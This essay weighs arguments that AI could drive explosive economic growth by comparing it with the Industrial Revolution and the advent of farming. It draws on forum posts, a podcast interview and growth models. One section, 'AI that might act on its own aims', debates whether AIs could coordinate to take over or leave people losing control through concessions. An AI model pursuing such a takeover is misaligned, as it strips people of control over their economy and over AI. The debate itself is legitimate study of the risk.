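Britain's growth sped up partly because its economy came to depend less on land. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this explanation to AI. In its account, cities and early manufacturing grew from 1600 to 1800 despite a shortage of land, and steam power then allowed a rapid switch to coal. It compares those two centuries with 1970 to 2022, when the software industry grew but the economy still depended on labour. If AI could replace labour as coal replaced land, the number of workers would no longer limit output.

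This account oversimplifies the timing. British steam engines added almost nothing to growth before 1830, and coal already supplied about half of the country's energy in 1700. Britain reduced its dependence on land over a long period, so its history gives little reason to expect a sudden change once the right technology arrives.

Labour is probably harder to replace than land. Land mostly supplied food, animal feed and fuel, and coal could take over much of that. Labour has far more diverse uses, as the post acknowledges. The economy might still need people to build data centres, to do work that AI can't, or to provide services such as health care, on which people spend more as they get richer.

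People also find new work. Kishtainy notes that new tasks for workers became more important in the second half of the nineteenth century and raised wages. AI could have a similar effect if, for example, it increased the demand for teachers and nurses by making individual teaching or treatment possible, though he says recent AI has mostly aimed at automation. These considerations suggest a slower and smoother change than a simple comparison with land would.

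Nobody knows which jobs AI will eventually be able to do, so the post proposes measuring the current labour share of AI's whole supply chain. That chain includes software, chip design, chip factories and their equipment, data centres and electricity.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service. The developer pays $25 to its own staff and $60 to its suppliers, and keeps $15. Labour's share appears to be 25%. But if 40% of what the suppliers receive eventually goes to workers, the true share is 49%.

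In Zeira's growth model, a smaller labour share of income means faster growth. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.7% when workers receive 60% of income, 10% when they receive 10%, and 33% when they receive 3%. For the whole economy to grow like this, AI would also have to make up most of it. The post says many people track AI's growth but nobody serious has estimated its dependence on labour.

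A reader replied that such estimates would be imprecise, because a job's remaining skills may still limit output after AI has taken over the others. A more basic problem is that Zeira's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, people can earn most of the income until machines learn to do the last tasks. Explosive growth could therefore be close even if labour's share of income in the AI supply chain were high. It could also be far away when that share was low, since labour's share could rise again as chips and machines became more plentiful.

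The post points out that substitution doesn't have to happen at any particular speed. Its argument is compatible both with *AI 2027* and with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

Christiano's comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggest a reason why AI could cause a more abrupt change than industry did. He thinks farming is the only past transition with an obvious reason to be sudden. A society's food is what it finds plus what it grows, so the growth rate of the total can change quickly once crops become large relative to wild food. Industry and agriculture complemented each other, which smoothed the transition to industry. AI that could do entire jobs would add to human labour much as crops added to wild food, so the takeoff would look more like the beginning of farming. AI that mainly assisted people would produce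 something closer to industrialization.

### Copying workers and automating research

England's population would have taken almost 900 years to grow 100-fold at its eighteenth-century pace. An AI developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips and electricity allow, and it can fit more copies on the same chips by making the model more efficient.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu estimated that running a model of a given ability had become perhaps 100 times cheaper between OpenAI's original GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The same chips could therefore run about 100 times as many copies. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had just founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and Patel, who interviewed them, was an investor.

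A new copy of an AI also starts with everything the original learned in training. *You Better Mechanize*, a highly critical reply to the interview, points out that people, by contrast, live for about 80 years and spend roughly a third of their lives learning or teaching.

If these copies could do research, they would restore the feedback loop between people and ideas that weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Karnofsky makes this argument on Cold Takes, using examples such as an imaginary machine that duplicates people. His case rests mainly on growth theory, with the historical record as additional support. If growth didn't accelerate in the past, his case would be somewhat weaker, but the theory would be unaffected.

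Erdil used China to argue that AI could bring faster growth than any past industrialization. China accumulated capital and adopted foreign technology, but its labour force didn't expand enormously, whereas AI would allow the workforce and its equipment to grow together. *You Better Mechanize* objects that China did in effect gain workers, by moving people out of very unproductive jobs.

Patel described an even faster loop within AI development. Automated researchers find ways to run AI more cheaply, so a company can afford more of them and run more experiments on its existing chips. Besiroglu accepted the logic but said estimates of the return to research left it unclear whether progress would accelerate or merely stay exponential. He also thought a shortage of chips would limit experiments. Software outside AI had improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware, and progress in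 AI software sped up only when developers began to use much more computation.

Patel doubted that this showed cause and effect. He mentioned OpenAI, which had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computation, and a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with one-thirtieth of their computation they would still make a third of their usual progress. By that estimate, AIs that did research while thinking 30 times faster than people, using the same total computation, would make 30 × 1/3 = 10 times as much progress.

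Erdil thought individuals were poorly placed to judge how much progress depends on computation, because a researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries that others make with many. Nobody has observed an entire industry trying to make progress with a thirtieth of its computation, so the survey may greatly understate the bottleneck.

Besiroglu said that if AI reached general human ability as early as 2027, a rapid acceleration from software alone would be quite likely, because software must have driven much of the progress by then. Research feedback makes AI growth more likely to be fast and abrupt than industrial growth was, but how much more depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

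### The "horsepower explosion"

Besiroglu thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion is misleading, and compares it to "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Physical power increased enormously, but he says changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities may have mattered as much. He expects AI to be one of many changes that together speed up growth.

The historical half of the comparison is sound, since steam accounted for only a small part of British productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution. Patel cited the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. Besiroglu agreed that a shortage of intelligence isn't holding back growth there.

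*You Better Mechanize* calls this view a "zombie idea". It accepts that things other than reasoning limit growth, but argues that good reasoning helps people overcome those limits, and that societies wouldn't spend so much on education if it didn't. It also describes it as strange that Besiroglu and Erdil argued at length that AI would face bottlenecks and then forecast growth of 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the horsepower comparison to argue against a sudden explosion within a few AI laboratories, not against very fast growth. Their position is consistent because they expect labour, capital and technology all to expand at once. Erdil expected AI that could do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat sooner.

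The comparison is weakest for research. More horsepower didn't by itself lead to new uses for horsepower, whereas more intelligence could be applied to finding new uses for intelligence and designing the complementary changes that Besiroglu lists. Making those changes would still require buildings, equipment and permission.

### Factories and electricity

Erdil's example of a slow physical build-up was Thomas Edison's light bulb. The basic idea was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments. American homes around 1880 also had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and lines. AI developers had an easier start because their customers already had computers, electricity and the internet. This makes AI's early spread more likely to be fast, but it doesn't help build the chip factories, power stations and robots that a much larger AI economy would need.

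How fast an economy can grow depends on how much physical capital it needs. Suppose machines do all the work, the economy invests half its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Its annual growth rate is then 0.5/K − 0.05, where K is the capital it needs, measured in years of output.

| Capital needed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of output | 12% | 6.3 years |
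| 2 years | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 95% | 1 year |

Rich economies now use capital worth very roughly three years of output. Removing the need for workers would make such an economy grow extremely fast by historical standards, but output would double in one year only if machines could produce their own value in about six months. If machines gradually became cheaper or more productive, output would double over four years before it doubled in one, unless the whole improvement took less than about four years. Physical capital therefore makes a takeoff more likely to pass Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff.

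Rich countries now invest far less than half of their output. In Hanson's 1998 model, people's reluctance to wait for a return normally limits how much they invest. If a technology raised returns enough, only the world's wealth would limit investment.

Patel suggested that AI might avoid the wider economy by building a Shenzhen-like city of robot factories in the desert. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion from software alone. But chipmaking depends on materials from many parts of the world, and AI systems used widely would gather more data to learn from. He thought the fastest growth could still begin in a small part of the world, as it did during the Industrial Revolution.

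In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that extremely capable AI would not transform the world quickly unless it also sped up physical production. They describe three stages:

- AI directs human workers, many of whom are far less productive than the best workers in the same kind of job.
- Robots run factories without human labour, and build more robots and factories.
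- Nanotechnology builds structures atom by atom.

The first stage could be quick, because it uses people and factories that already exist. It would also give some warning before robot factories began to multiply, though Hadshar and Davidson say that people could choose not to go through all the stages.

Electricity and chips also limit the growth of AI itself. Besiroglu estimated in 2025 that developers could increase training computation another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before data centres, chip factories and power supplies took up a sizeable share of world output. At the recent pace of four- to fivefold a year, that increase would take five or six years. After that, AI could keep improving as quickly only if better software made up for slower growth in computation.

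### AI that might act on its own aims

Factory owners, governments and armies decided how to use the steam engine, which had no aims of its own. An AI that plans and acts for itself could take part in deciding who controls the additional output. A growth curve doesn't measure who controls that output, because world output could double every four years whether or not people were in control.

In the interview, Erdil accepted that AIs would eventually do most of the economy's work and could probably take over if they coordinated. But he thought being able to take over wouldn't give them a reason to. The United States could invade Guatemala, for example, but would gain little from it. AIs would develop within existing laws and markets, and if they already received nearly all the income, they would gain little from seizing what people owned.

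Patel answered with the example of the East India Company, which traded with the Mughal Empire before taking over much of India. He also argued that AIs would coordinate more easily than people because many would be copies of one another. Besiroglu replied that war is wasteful, so both sides would have an incentive to negotiate, and that a difference in aims is not enough to cause a conflict. Patel pointed out that people could still lose control through a peaceful settlement, if they accepted small concessions because they knew they would lose a war.

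Industrial growth can't settle this disagreement because industrial machines never had to choose between cooperating with people and conquering them. A gradual takeoff might give people more time to notice a danger and respond, but it doesn't make an AI's aims any safer.

### How few precedents there are

Patel chose colonial companies and Erdil chose restrained great powers, and their forecasts followed from those choices. Arguments from the Industrial Revolution have the same problem, because their conclusions depend on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. Here that set contains the well-recorded Industrial Revolution, the poorly recorded transition to farming, and perhaps the emergence of humans.

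In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, Holtz objects that people who speak of "phase shifts" may be persuading themselves that history follows a law. He asks why two transitions should be the start of a regular series, or why a formula with a few parameters should describe it. Erdil replies that, for similar reasons, nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either.

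The way people choose the cases is a bigger problem than how few there are. Farming and industry are included because growth accelerated after them. The water mill, the printing press, electricity and the computer also changed a great deal, but none of them set off a comparable acceleration by itself. History suggests that AI will have a modest effect on growth if it belongs with major inventions in general, and an enormous effect if it belongs with the transitions that changed how the whole economy grows. The growth record can't show which group AI belongs to, so forecasters have to decide this from what AI can do.

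The two main cases also seem to have had different causes. *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that farming raised productivity about as much as industry did but didn't make land less important. Industrialization did make land less important, so that change explains only the industrial acceleration.

In a discussion with Christiano about the causes of industrialization, Garfinkel listed seven ways farming economies differed from modern ones, including energy sources, transport speed, education, finance and attitudes to commerce. Christiano answered that a longer list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because separate causes would normally change at different times and produce gradual growth. Garfinkel replied that the causes did change within the same few centuries, and that historians often describe one change as leading to another.

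By Christiano's reasoning, AI takeoff could be more abrupt than the Industrial Revolution if a single ability, such as doing any job a person can, were enough to speed up growth. If Besiroglu is right that many other changes have to accompany that ability, AI takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman draws a more cautious lesson from the uncertainty. His accelerating model gives so much weight to extreme outcomes that even slight belief in it should change a forecast. Someone who gave the model a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise expected no explosion, would put the chance of explosive growth by 2047, the model's median date, at about 2.5%. That is high enough to justify some preparation but far too low to predict an explosion by then.

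### Industrial growth as one S-curve

A commenter on Garfinkel's work suggested another reading of the same record, in which the world is partway up an S-curve. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off as people run out of transformative inventions to make. If AI is one of the last such inventions, it might prolong industrial growth for a while without starting a faster kind.

The economic historian Anton Howes argued in the same discussion that each new technology or institution eventually gives diminishing returns. When tractors replaced ploughs, for example, the first few hundred farmers to adopt them may have gained a great deal, but the total gain had a limit. Continued growth therefore needs a series of new technologies.

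Commenters disagreed about whether industries normally follow this pattern. One thought that most grow quickly and then level off or decline, and that many small S-curves could add up to one large one. Christiano replied that adoption of a technology has to level off, since it can't exceed 100%, but that productivity in semiconductors, farming and batteries has risen fairly steadily for decades or longer. Another commenter cited studies in which some trends, such as the prices of certain chemicals, had been exponential for more than 30 years. The first commenter thought many of the lines in one study's graphs flattened, but hadn't tested this.

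On a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the final level has been reached, so at half the final level it is half what it was at the start. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, rising about 20-fold. If income follows a logistic curve and its growth rate has fallen by less than a tenth in that time, income is still no more than about a tenth of its final level and would rise at least roughly tenfold more. Other S-curves flatten more suddenly, so the remaining rise could be smaller.

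Slower growth wouldn't prove that there was a ceiling, since percentage growth also falls indefinitely in Philippon's additive model, where productivity never stops rising.

An S-curve is also compatible with a later AI takeoff. Garfinkel mentions a common account, which he calls a "three s-curve" model, in which growth slowed during both the hunting and farming eras until a breakthrough restarted it, with industry as the third curve. He thinks it more likely that growth before industry was irregular and stayed below some rough upper limit. If the three-curve account were right, growth could slow for decades and then accelerate because of AI. The new growth would presumably level off too, but nobody could tell from its early years how high it would go.
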